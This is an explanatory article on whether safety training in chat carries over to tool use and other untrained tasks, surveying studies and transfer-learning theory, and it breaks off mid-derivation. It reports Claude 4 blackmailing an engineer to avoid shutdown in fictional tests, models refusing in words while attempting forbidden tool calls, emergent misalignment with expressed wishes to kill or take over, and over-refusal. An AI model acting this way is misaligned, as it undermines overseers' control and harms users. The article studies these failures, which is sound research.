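# When safety training on many tasks carries over to tasks it did not cover

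## Transfer of safety training: the question and its terms

Safety training teaches a language model how to behave, such as declining to help plan a bombing or admitting that it does not know something. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers can write safety examples only for situations they have thought of, and a model with millions of users is soon used in others. So they train on some situations and hope that the behaviour carries over to the rest. When it does, researchers call this transfer.

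Suppose developers train a model in chat to refuse harmful requests. When a user asks for help moving money out of a client's account without the required approval, the model declines. A bank later deploys the same model with tools, which are functions the model can call to act on other software. If a user makes the same request there, the harmful response is a function call that starts a wire transfer, and the model's training included no examples of declining to make such a call.

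*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request was posed both as plain chat and with tools available. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as entering "skip_approval" where the call required an approval ticket. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Some of that gap may come from phrasing, since the tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools. Command R had the lowest figure because it rarely called tools. It did so on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

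A model can even refuse in words and attempt the forbidden act in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of February 2026. When the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools freely, the model refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases. Instructions to check authorisation before each call reduced the share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call to between 1% and 31%, depending on the model. Models that also take images have a similar weakness. Across three benchmarks, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports more failures to refuse with tools than without.

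Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose, in fictional test scenarios, to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attributed this mostly to a gap in what the safety training covered. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

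### How training instils safe behaviour

Developers mainly use two methods, usually one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce those responses, word by word, when it sees the matching prompts. If some examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, the model learns to refuse, and it does not need many such examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

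In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI combined the methods for GPT-5. For the fine-tuning stage they showed a model each prompt together with the relevant safety policy, recorded its reasoning and answer, and threw out the unsafe answers. They then trained on the prompt without the policy, so that the model would learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement-learning stage each response earned a reward

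r = h × s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A thorough answer that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0 and earns nothing. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can still earn a good deal.

Both methods act only on the prompts that developers include in training. Neither the reward nor the fine-tuning objective covers situations they left out, so the model's behaviour in those situations is a by-product of the parameters that training produced.

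### Source, target, domain and task

A source task is one that developers trained the model on, and a target task is one that they test it on but did not train it on. In the bank example, refusing harmful requests in chat is the source task and handling the same requests with tools is the target task.

The word "task" also has a narrower sense. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separate a prompt's domain, which is what it is about, from its task, which is what the model has to do with it. They cross three domains (medicine, finance, sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique, summarisation) to get twelve cells. They can then train on one cell and test on all twelve to see whether changing the domain or changing the task does more to stop a behaviour from spreading. In these terms, the bank changed the task and kept the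 domain. A developer who had responded by adding refusals about more subjects to the chat data would have covered more domains but still had no examples of the new task.

Transfer is a change in behaviour on a target task caused by training on source tasks. Measuring it therefore requires a comparison with models that did not have the source training. Gupta's and Cartagena's groups show that refusal in chat does not guarantee safe tool use, but neither compared its models with versions that had never had refusal training, which might have made far more unsafe calls. Their results therefore can't be used to determine how much the refusal training helped.

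Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, come closer to measuring transfer itself. They fine-tuned open-weight models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then tested whether the models would still call a web-retrieval tool when given such requests. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the model made fewer unsafe calls and kept using the tool for harmless requests. Continued harmless use matters because a model that stops calling tools altogether also makes no unsafe calls. The text training therefore carried over partly to tool use in some models, though some unsafe calls remained and each result rests on a single training run.

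This was zero-shot transfer, meaning the training contained no examples from the target task. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes behaviour on another worse. Over-refusal is a familiar case. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), existing safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts while making them safer against malicious ones.

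Much of the theory on this question comes from two neighbouring fields. Multitask learning trains one model on many tasks together, so that what the model learns for one can help with the others. Meta-learning trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. A typical meta-learning procedure picks a task, lets the model adapt to a few examples of it, scores the adapted model on further examples, and then changes the starting parameters so that the next adaptation goes better. This procedure assumes that a few examples of each new task will be available. The bank's model gets no examples of improper wire requests before it has to handle a real one.

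### How to measure transfer

Suppose a developer uses a different method to train each of three models, A, B and C, to refuse harmful medical requests in chat. The invented scores below are the percentages of harmful requests that each model handles safely.

| Model | Medical chat (source) | Legal chat (target) | Medical requests with tools (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 40 | 40 | 30 |
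| Same amount of ordinary training, no safety data | 45 | 50 | 35 |
| A | 95 | 85 | 60 |
| B | 95 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 20 |

All three models score 95 on medical chat, so a developer who looked only at that column would have no reason to prefer one. A gained 35 points over the ordinary-training model on legal chat and 25 with tools. B gained nothing on either target, perhaps because it learned to react to medical vocabulary. C improved on legal chat but became worse with tools, which is negative transfer. Since the same source-task score is compatible with all three patterns, it is not evidence for or against transfer.

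The second row is needed to interpret B's result. B's legal score rose ten points from the starting model, but ordinary training produced the same rise, so the gain is not evidence of transfer. Researchers call this kind of comparison model a compute-matched baseline because it gets the same amount of training without the data or reward being tested. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning. One trained only on the standard data and served as the baseline, while the other had 5% of that data replaced with conversations that rewarded good conduct.

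The target columns require held-out data, and holding out a domain takes care because a single prompt can belong to more than one. For example, a prompt that is mainly about harassment may also ask for help with a weapon. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted to train on one category of harm and test on another, so they first removed every training example that belonged to both. Otherwise, a good score on the held-out category could have resulted from training on those examples.

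The tests should also come from a different source than the training data. If the same team uses the same generator to write both, the two will share a style and assumptions about what a dangerous situation looks like, and a model can learn those. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 evaluations that existed independently of their dataset. Results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this precaution is worthwhile. They trained models on scenarios that closely resembled their honeypot evaluations, which are fictional situations that give a model both an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Misbehaviour fell on the honeypots but not on separate automated audits, which the training scenarios did not resemble.

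### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on other tasks involves bad behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some answers it expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

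Their controls make it hard to attribute the effect to fine-tuning in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the data framed it as educational. The second control is more telling because it suggests that the effect depends on giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user, which is a kind of betrayal, while using such code in a security lesson harms nobody.

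Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and then got it from wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though it gives the model only a score for each response and no example to copy.

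Estimates of how common the effect is vary a good deal with who measures it and how. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions its researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they trained on insecure code showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

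Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a stricter test. They drop every test item from the domain of the fine-tuning data and compare each model with its own earlier self. For nearly every harmful dataset they also train a control on the same prompts with good responses. They then express the rise in a bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

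Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that goes from deceiving in 60% of cases to 80% therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that goes from 0% to 50%. Averaged over eight behaviours and 13 fine-tuning datasets, eight open-weight models ranged from 0.565 (Ministral-3-14B) to 0.001 (Qwen3.8-27B), with no clear relation to size. Both extremes are somewhat uncertain. Ministral also lost general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence, and the fine-tuning method may have modified too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to change the model much. A short list of questions can also miss spread to other behaviours. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code data gave an average score of zero across these models on the original eight questions, but it still raised discrimination by 0.18.

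Narrow training can change conduct well outside its domain, in some models and not in others. Does good conduct spread in the same way? Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This is encouraging, but their model had behaved well before and may only have returned to its earlier behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues used their rewarded conversations to test a different case, teaching a model good conduct that it did not already have. The spread of good conduct must also meet a higher standard. Malicious answers to 6% of unrelated questions are enough to show that misconduct spreads, but a model that declined only 6% of improper transfers would be useless to a bank.

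## How training tasks teach a representation that new tasks can use

Before anyone trained chatbots to be safe, theorists had studied how much a learner gains on a new task from having trained on others. They found that it can gain a great deal, provided that all the tasks depend on the same features of the input and that the training tasks together use every feature the new task needs. The proofs concern much simpler learners than language models, and they assume that the learner gets at least a few examples of the new task. But they give an exact meaning to the advice that safety training should be "diverse".

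### Shared features and separate heads

Take a prompt x. A function h turns it into a short list of numbers, such as how much harm the request would do and how well the evidence supports a claim in it. These numbers are the features, and h is the shared representation, because every task uses the same one. Each task j also has a small function of its own, f_j, which turns the features into an answer. This is the task's head. The model's output on task j is

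f_j(h(x)).

The head for "should the model refuse?" might use only the harm number, and the head for "should the model admit that it is unsure?" might use only the evidence number. Neither head has to determine from raw text what counts as harmful or well supported, because h does that for both. In an ordinary neural network, h would be all the layers except the last, which would be the head.

In the first stage of training, the learner fits h and the heads for all the training tasks together, using examples from every training task. In the second stage, it freezes h and fits one new head to a few examples of the new task. If h is good, the second stage is easy, because a head has far fewer parameters than h.

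### Tasks drawn from an environment

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2000, gave this idea its first general theory. Baxter imagined a learner that meets a stream of related tasks, all drawn at random from one "environment". Reading handwriting is an example. Telling an A from every other character is one task and telling a B from every other character is another, and a step that straightens tilted characters helps with both. Baxter showed that the number of examples needed for each task grows in proportion to

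a + b/t,

where t is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, and b measures how many possible sets of features the learner has to choose among. With a = 20 and b = 10,000, a learner with one task needs on the order of 10,020 examples. With 100 tasks it needs about 120 of each. Baxter also describes an earlier experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 characters it had never seen.

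*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) sharpened the analysis and extended it to a very broad class of representations and heads. It bounds the average error on a new task from the same environment. The part of the bound due to learning the representation h shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training tasks, so collecting more examples of the same tasks does not reduce it.

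When training tasks are drawn at random, more examples of each task cannot make up for a feature that none of the tasks uses. Suppose one task in a hundred depends on some rare feature. If a developer draws 50 training tasks, there is a 61% chance that none of them uses it (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). Even a million examples of each task would then teach the learner nothing about the feature. The average error on new tasks stays low, because few of them need the feature. But that is little reassurance about safety, because people who try to misuse a model choose their requests and can keep choosing ones that need the feature.

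### What a new task costs

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, dropped the random draw. They put a condition on the training tasks themselves, which they call task diversity, and proved a bound for any new task within a stated set. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)] + √[C(F) / m].

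Excess error means error beyond what the true features and the true head would give. The symbols are:

- t, the number of training tasks, and n, the number of examples of each, so that n·t is the size of the whole training set;
- m, the number of examples of the new task;
- C(H), the complexity of the set of representations the learner chooses from, which for many models grows with the number of parameters;
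- C(F), the same quantity for a head;
- ν (the Greek letter nu), the diversity of the training tasks, where a smaller value means less diversity.

Complexity here means how well functions from the set can match random noise. If they can match noise well, a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that the learner has found the right function.

The part of the bound with 1/ν in front is the error from an imperfect h. Inside the square root, C(H) is divided by n·t because the examples from all the tasks help to learn the representation. Each training task also has its own head, which is fitted only to that task's n examples, so the heads contribute t·C(F) divided by n·t, or C(F)/n, however many tasks there are. The remaining part, √[C(F)/m], is the error from fitting the new head. It does not include C(H) because the learner has already learned h from the training tasks.

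Suppose C(H) is 10,000 and C(F) is 10. The learner then needs m = 1,000 examples to reduce the error term for the new head to 0.1. A learner that started from scratch would need about a million examples for the same result, because it would have to learn both h and the head from the new task alone.

The proof has three steps. First, pooling the training data makes the error from a wrong representation h small on average across the training tasks. Second, if the training tasks are diverse, that small average also limits the error on the worst-case new task. Third, fitting a small head to m examples from the new task adds only the error usual for small models. Only the second step is specific to transfer, so diversity needs a precise definition.

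A learner may end up with a wrong representation h′. Its excess error on a task is the error that remains, beyond the unavoidable amount, when the best possible head is fitted on top of h′. The training tasks have diversity ν if, for every h′, the excess error on the new task where h′ works worst is at most 1/ν times the average excess error on the training tasks. (The full definition also allows a small fixed amount of slack, which reappears in the bound.) Low error in training therefore implies low error on new tasks when ν is large, but implies very little when ν is close to zero.

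The "worst new task" comes from a set that the theorist has to specify. The choice of set matters in practice because the same training tasks can be diverse enough for one set and useless for a wider one.

### Ten heads in two dimensions

Diversity is easy to calculate when each head is a list of weights, one for each feature, and its output is the weighted sum of the features. If α_j is the vector of weights for task j, its outer product α_j α_jᵀ is a square table in which each entry is one weight times another. The diversity ν is, up to a constant factor, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of these tables over all the training tasks. This eigenvalue is the average squared weight that the tasks put on the direction in feature space they use least.

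Suppose there are two features, harm and evidence, and ten training tasks whose heads have length one. A refusal task uses only harm, so its head is (1, 0), while an honesty task uses only evidence and has the head (0, 1). With nine refusal tasks and one honesty task, the average table has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so ν is 0.1.

| Refusal tasks | Honesty tasks | Eigenvalues | ν | Worst-case multiplier, 1/ν |
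|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | no limit |

The multipliers follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose training has left h exactly right about harm but somewhat wrong about evidence, so that every honesty task has an error of e and refusal tasks have none. With nine refusal tasks and one honesty task, the developer sees an average error of 0.1e, a tenth of the error on the next honesty task. With five of each, the average is 0.5e. With ten refusal tasks, it is zero however large e is.

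A better learning method would not fix the ten-refusal case. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, point out that if the training heads leave one feature unused, the training data contain no information about it. The missing feature could be anything the other features do not already cover.

The nine refusal tasks have identical heads, so ν is the same whether they are all about weapons or cover nine subjects, such as weapons, fraud, malware and stalking, which would look varied to the developer. Adding refusal tasks on 90 more subjects would lower ν to 0.01 and worsen the bound, even though the honesty task and its data would still be there and the model may have lost nothing about honesty. This is a weakness of the bound, which allows for the possibility that all the training error is in the honesty task. Still, the more refusal tasks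 there are, the less an honesty failure shows in the overall average score.

Using every feature somewhere in training is also not enough. If ten tasks all ask for an overall quality rating in which harm and evidence count equally, every head is (0.71, 0.71) and ν is zero, even though every task uses both features. The tasks teach only the sum of the two features, and nothing in training requires the learner to separate them, so there is no guarantee for a new task that needs only one.

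When all heads have length one, the eigenvalues add up to one, so with r features the smallest eigenvalue can be at most 1/r. Even a perfectly balanced set of tasks over 100 features therefore has a worst-case multiplier of 100. Nobody knows how many features good conduct depends on, but it is surely more than two.

The calculation does not require h to be simple. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin apply the same eigenvalue condition when h is a deep neural network, as long as the heads are lists of weights. For other kinds of heads, the general definition still applies, but ν may have no convenient formula.

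### Can a learner actually find h?

A theorem about the best-fitting h is of limited use if no practical method can find that h. Fitting h and the heads together is a hard optimisation problem in general, and *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* assumes that the learner solves it. For the case where h is also linear, the companion paper on linear representations shows that every local minimum of a suitable training objective (a point that small adjustments cannot improve) lies close to the true features. This suggests that ordinary gradient-based training can find them.

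The same paper gives a more direct method. It takes the outer product of each training input with itself, multiplies it by the square of the correct answer, and averages the results over all examples from all tasks. Answers vary only with the relevant features, so large answers tend to come with inputs that have large components in those directions, and the top r directions of the average estimate h. The method can work even when no task has enough examples to be learned on its own. The paper also proves a lower bound, which shows that no method could need far fewer examples, at least when the tasks are well spread out.

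With d input numbers and r features, a learner that ignores the earlier tasks has an error of about d/m on the new one. Transfer reduces this to about r/m, plus the error in learning h, which shrinks as the training set grows. For 1,000 input numbers and 10 features, learning the new task takes roughly a hundredth of the examples.

### The inputs have to match as well

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked on the same setting at about the same time, with weight-vector heads and squared error. For a linear h their bound, in the notation used above, is roughly

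d·r / (n·t) + r / m.

As before, all n·t training examples help learn h, and the new task's own examples are needed only to learn its head. The error falls faster with more data than in the general bound. Four times as many training examples cut the first part of the error to a quarter, while the general bound would only halve it. Diversity is again measured by the smallest eigenvalue, which Du and colleagues require to be within a constant factor of its maximum, 1/r. In the two-feature example, the even split reaches this maximum and the nine-to-one split reaches a fifth of it.

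The main result bounds the average over randomly chosen new tasks, with no feature favoured. For one particular new task, which could be the worst case, the bound is up to r times larger. This larger bound applies to a bank that deploys a model, because the bank cares about improper transfers rather than the average over tasks it will never run.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin assume that every task, old or new, draws its inputs from the same distribution. In the linear case, Du and colleagues let the inputs differ between tasks, but require the training inputs to vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. A number c measures how well the training inputs meet this condition, and the error from learning h grows in proportion to 1/c. If the new task's inputs vary 20 times as much in some direction as the training inputs do, c is at most 0.05 and that error may be 20 times as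 large.

This condition explains a failure that head diversity cannot. In the earlier invented comparison, model B's medical refusals did not carry over to legal requests, even though both kinds of refusal need the same head. Suppose that every harmful prompt in its training was medical and every harmless one was not. Then no training input varied in the direction "harmful without being medical". Legal requests vary in that direction, so c is zero. Adding more medical refusals would not help, but adding harmful prompts from other fields and harmless medical prompts would. Only some training tasks need to include them, since Du and colleagues note that their result still holds if a constant fraction of the tasks cover the new inputs.

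Du and colleagues also proved similar results for linear models and networks with one hidden layer without limiting the number of features. These results address the objection that the theory does not apply to large modern networks because they do not compress their input into a short list of features. Instead of limiting the number of features, the proofs limit the overall size of the weights, which standard training methods often do anyway. They also require stronger assumptions. Inputs must vary in the same way across all tasks, and for the networks they must come from the same distribution. The new task must also come from a distribution defined by the training tasks.

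### Imitation and reinforcement learning

So far the learner has only predicted answers, but safety training teaches a model what to do. The theory has counterparts to both main methods of safety training.

Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, studied agents that learn to predict which action an expert took in each situation, much as a language model does in supervised fine-tuning. The agent learns h from demonstrations of several tasks, freezes it, and fits a head to a few demonstrations of a new task. Chan and colleagues define diversity almost exactly as above and call it σ. They measure the worst-case error on the situations that arise in the new task, so σ can be low because those situations are unfamiliar as well as because features are missing.

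Their bound has the expected form. The error from learning h shrinks with the total number of training demonstrations and grows as σ falls, and the error from the new head shrinks with the number of new demonstrations. Acting over many steps adds a further problem, because one mistake can lead the agent into situations that the expert never showed it. To turn prediction error into lost reward, Chan and colleagues take its square root and multiply by

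2√2 / (1 − γ)²,

where γ says how much each further step counts compared with the one before. For γ = 0.99 the multiplier is about 28,000. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the most an agent could possibly lose is 100. The bound therefore rules nothing out until the prediction error is below roughly 0.00001. It supports the claim that diverse demonstrations help in principle, but it could not certify an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

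The experiments are more encouraging than that number. In four simulated environments, including a swinging pendulum and a two-legged walker, agents generally did better as the number of training tasks and demonstrations grew. Compared with agents trained only on the new task with the same number of new demonstrations, they did better in the two more complex environments and about as well in the two simpler ones. Extra demonstrations of the new task helped only a little, which makes sense if h is the hard part. Chan and colleagues also concede that there is still no practical way to measure diversity before training, which is a serious gap for developers because they have to choose the tasks first.

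*Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) proves a transfer result for contextual bandits, a reinforcement learning setting in which the agent sees a situation, picks one action and immediately receives a reward. Training a language model on single responses is roughly a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the situation, the whole response as the action, and the grader's score as the reward.

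Lu and colleagues require two conditions. First, the new task's head must be a weighted sum of the old heads, with weights that are not large. Second, the new task's inputs must be predictable from inputs the agent saw in training.

The weights need a limit because large weights magnify errors in the learned tasks. Suppose two training tasks have heads (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), so that the second is nearly a copy of the first but also depends slightly on the evidence. The honesty head (0, 1) is in their span, since it equals 10 times the second minus 9.95 times the first. But those weights also multiply any errors in the two learned tasks, and in the worst case the result is about 20 times the error in either. Training tasks that involve honesty only slightly are therefore a weak foundation for learning a task that depends entirely on it.

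Under these conditions, Lu and colleagues bound the total reward that the agent loses over m steps of the new task by an expression of the form

A·m + r·√m.

The r·√m part is the loss from learning the new head. It grows more slowly than m, so this loss per step shrinks with practice. A is the error from an imperfect h. Because the agent has frozen h, it keeps losing up to A on every step, however long it practises. Only more training on the original tasks, or original tasks that cover the new inputs better, will reduce A.

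In one experiment, each task assigned its own secret reward to each digit from 0 to 9, and the agent chose among pictures of handwritten digits, so all the tasks shared the skill of recognising digits. Agents that had learned the representation h from five or ten such tasks lost much less reward on three new tasks than agents with a random h, and more training tasks helped. But the bound gets worse if the number of tasks rises while the steps per task stay fixed, so developers shouldn't use it to decide how many tasks to include.

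Lu and colleagues prove the transfer theorem only for single-step decisions. They also analyse joint training on many-step tasks, but they leave a transfer theorem for those tasks to future work, expecting no essential obstacle. Their evidence for many-step tasks comes from small mazes on a four-by-four grid. An h learned from ten mazes helped with new ones, while an h learned from a single maze led to no clear convergence. A language model that calls tools, reads the results and calls more tools is making many-step decisions, so the theorem does not yet cover the setting in which Gupta's and Cartagena's groups found refusals breaking down.

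### How much of this applies to a language model

These theorems are not about pretrained language models, so applying them to one requires a guess about what safety training does. Pretraining has plausibly already supplied most of the features. A model trained on court judgments, bank manuals and fraud reports can presumably distinguish an improper transfer from a proper one before anyone trains it to refuse. Safety training would then mainly change which features determine the response. The theorems neither prove nor assume this account.

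Small amounts of data were enough to teach refusal and to undo emergent misalignment, which fits the guess that the model already had the features it needed. If the features were missing, training would probably have taken far more data. But a model can also learn a shallow cue, such as medical vocabulary, from a few examples, so learning from little data doesn't show that it has learned the right feature.

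If the guess is right, h still takes a lot of training to learn, but the model only has to learn it once, and can then learn each new behaviour from a few examples of that behaviour. However, the variety that produced h came mostly from pretraining, so the theorems give little reason to think that more safety tasks would improve h.

The argument about missing information gives another reason to vary safety tasks. On a training set that consists only of chat, the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when no tools are available" give identical answers. Both rules may use features the model already has, but the data cannot determine which one it should follow, just as ten refusal tasks provide no information about evidence. This reasoning also applies to language models, so training inputs must still cover the new ones. The factor 1/ν does not carry over, because nobody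 knows how to calculate ν for such a model.

Other parts of the theory fit safety training badly. Safety training usually changes the parameters inside h along with everything else, whereas the theorems assume h is fixed before the new task arrives. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin name this kind of fine-tuning as a direction for future work. A language model also has no separate head for each task and no label identifying the task. One network produces every response and must infer from the prompt what kind of response is needed.

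The theorems also apply whether the new behaviour is good or bad. If the head α refuses harmful requests, then −α complies with exactly those requests, and it is just as easy to fit on top of the same h. A representation that makes harm easy to recognise therefore makes it easier to teach a model either to avoid harm or to cause it. The theorems guarantee that a model can learn a new behaviour quickly from examples, but they don't predict which behaviour it will show without any.

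This is the usual case in safety training. For the bank's model m is zero, so the error term for the new head, √[C(F)/m], has no upper limit. The model has to work out the right head from the prompt alone, which it can only have learned to do from its training tasks. None of these bounds gives the number of training tasks needed to learn this.

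## How many training tasks are enough when the new task brings no examples

A deployed model gets no examples of a new task, but its prompt usually describes the task through the operator's instructions, the list of tools and the user's request.

### Descriptions in place of examples

A model that reads task descriptions can learn one function g(s, x), where s is the description and x is the input, and use it for every task, old or new. It therefore does not need a separate head for each task.

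Suppose k numbers summarise a description, such as whether tools are available and how much authority the user has. Suppose also that the right head α is a fixed linear function of those numbers,

α = A·s,

with the same table A for every task. Training on one task, however thoroughly, reveals the right head for one value of s, so the whole task is a single data point about A. With fewer than k tasks, part of A stays undetermined. If "tools available" is zero in every training task, the data contain nothing about the column of A that deals with tools, and the bank's model can only guess. Real descriptions are text and the real function is surely not linear, but tasks still play the part that single examples play in ordinary learning.

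*Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper on robot control, tested a system that learned to link descriptions of tasks to ways of performing them. Its zero-shot performance improved as the number of training tasks grew. Unlabelled inputs from the new task can also serve as its description. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) uses a batch of them this way, and proves that the error approaches the best possible as the number of tasks and the amount of data grow.

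### How failures fall with the number of tasks

To say how many tasks are enough, theorists usually assume that training tasks and later tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like Baxter's environment. The simplest case is a finished model that fails on a share γ of all tasks. The chance that it passes n randomly drawn tasks is

(1 − γ)^n.

For γ = 1% and n = 300, this probability is just under 5%, so a model that passes all 300 fresh tasks probably fails on fewer than 1% of tasks.

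Training needs more tasks than testing because it picks one model out of many candidates. If a million candidates each fail on 1% of tasks, about 49,000 of them will pass 300 tasks by luck. The learner needs about ln(1,000,000/0.05)/0.01 ≈ 1,700 tasks to bring the chance that any of them passes all the tasks below 5%. Each task needs enough examples to show whether a candidate fails on it, but adding more doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed.

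A neural network has far too many possible settings to count this way. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) replaces the count with a number d, the domain shattering dimension. It is the size of the largest set of domains on which the candidates can succeed and fail in every possible pattern. If one candidate is safe only in law, another only in medicine, a third in both and a fourth in neither, then d is at least two. The paper defines a domain as any distribution of labelled examples, so the result also covers tasks, provided that one function can do well on all of them, as a function that reads the task description can.

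They proved that, after training on n random domains, the share of new domains on which the learner fails is at most of the order of

(d·log²n + log(1/δ)) / n,

where δ is the chance of an unlucky draw. "Fails" means that the error exceeds a chosen threshold. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a learner with d = 20 needs about 2,000 domains to fail on 1% of new ones. They also proved that no method could do much better in general, if one allows a slight enlargement of the family of domains. Nobody has measured d for a language model, so the formula gives developers a rate and no actual number of tasks.

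The guarantee also depends on how the learner uses its data. Dwork and colleagues' learner picks the candidate with the lowest error on its worst training domain. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data. In their example of how this goes wrong, one candidate has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has no errors on half the domains and an error of 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.25. Minimising the average selects the second candidate, even though it does no better than a coin toss on half the domains.

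There is little evidence from language models that adding more tasks helps more than adding data on each task. *Forge* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on hard optimisation problems, compared training on ten kinds of problem with training on three. The ten-task model scored 53.6 on outside benchmarks and the three-task model 53.0, although the ten-task model had 3.3 times less data per task. *Forge* calls this a striking finding, but 0.6 points is a small difference. The result does at least suggest that spreading the same data over more tasks does little harm to performance.

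### When deployment draws different tasks

Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks from the training distribution. If those tasks come up 20 times as often in deployment, the model will fail on 20% of deployment tasks. The bounds above do not apply to deployment tasks that had no chance of appearing in training.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a bound for this case. For any weighted mixture of the training domains,

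error on the new domain ≤ weighted average error on the training domains + L × W.

W is the distance between the new domain and the mixture, measured as the smallest average distance examples would have to move to turn one into the other. L limits how fast the loss can change as an example moves. More data from the same domains can reduce the average error but does not change L × W. To reduce L × W, a developer has to add domains that bring the mixture closer to deployment, which requires some idea of what deployment will be like.

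A model can handle some tasks that never appear in training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. Each task is a list of weights, and the training tasks come from a few low-dimensional subspaces. The trained model also handles tasks that combine directions from different subspaces, even when training had zero probability of producing them. Outside the span of the training tasks, it makes errors that depend on the angle between the new task and that span. This result is close to the task diversity condition for heads, and it suggests asking whether a new situation combines familiar elements or contains a new one.

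### The adaptation step that deployment leaves out

Meta-learning seems well suited to new tasks, but its best-known method needs examples of the new task, which are missing when the model is deployed. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) trains a model's starting parameters θ with two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the learner draws a task i and takes K examples of it, often only one to ten. It computes the loss L_i on those examples and moves the parameters one step in the direction that reduces it:

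θ′_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ),

where α is the size of the step. The learner does this separately for each task in a batch, always from the same θ. In the outer loop, it measures how well each adapted model θ′_i does on further examples of its own task, and changes the starting point to reduce the total loss:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ L_i(θ′_i).

The procedure treats whole tasks as training examples, as learning from descriptions does, but its outer loop scores only the adapted models, not θ itself. The outer gradient has to pass through the inner step because changing θ also changes the result of that step.

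A model with a single parameter shows why this matters. Let the parameter be the model's level of caution, let c_i be the right level for task i, and let the loss be (θ − c_i)². With α = 0.5, the inner step gives

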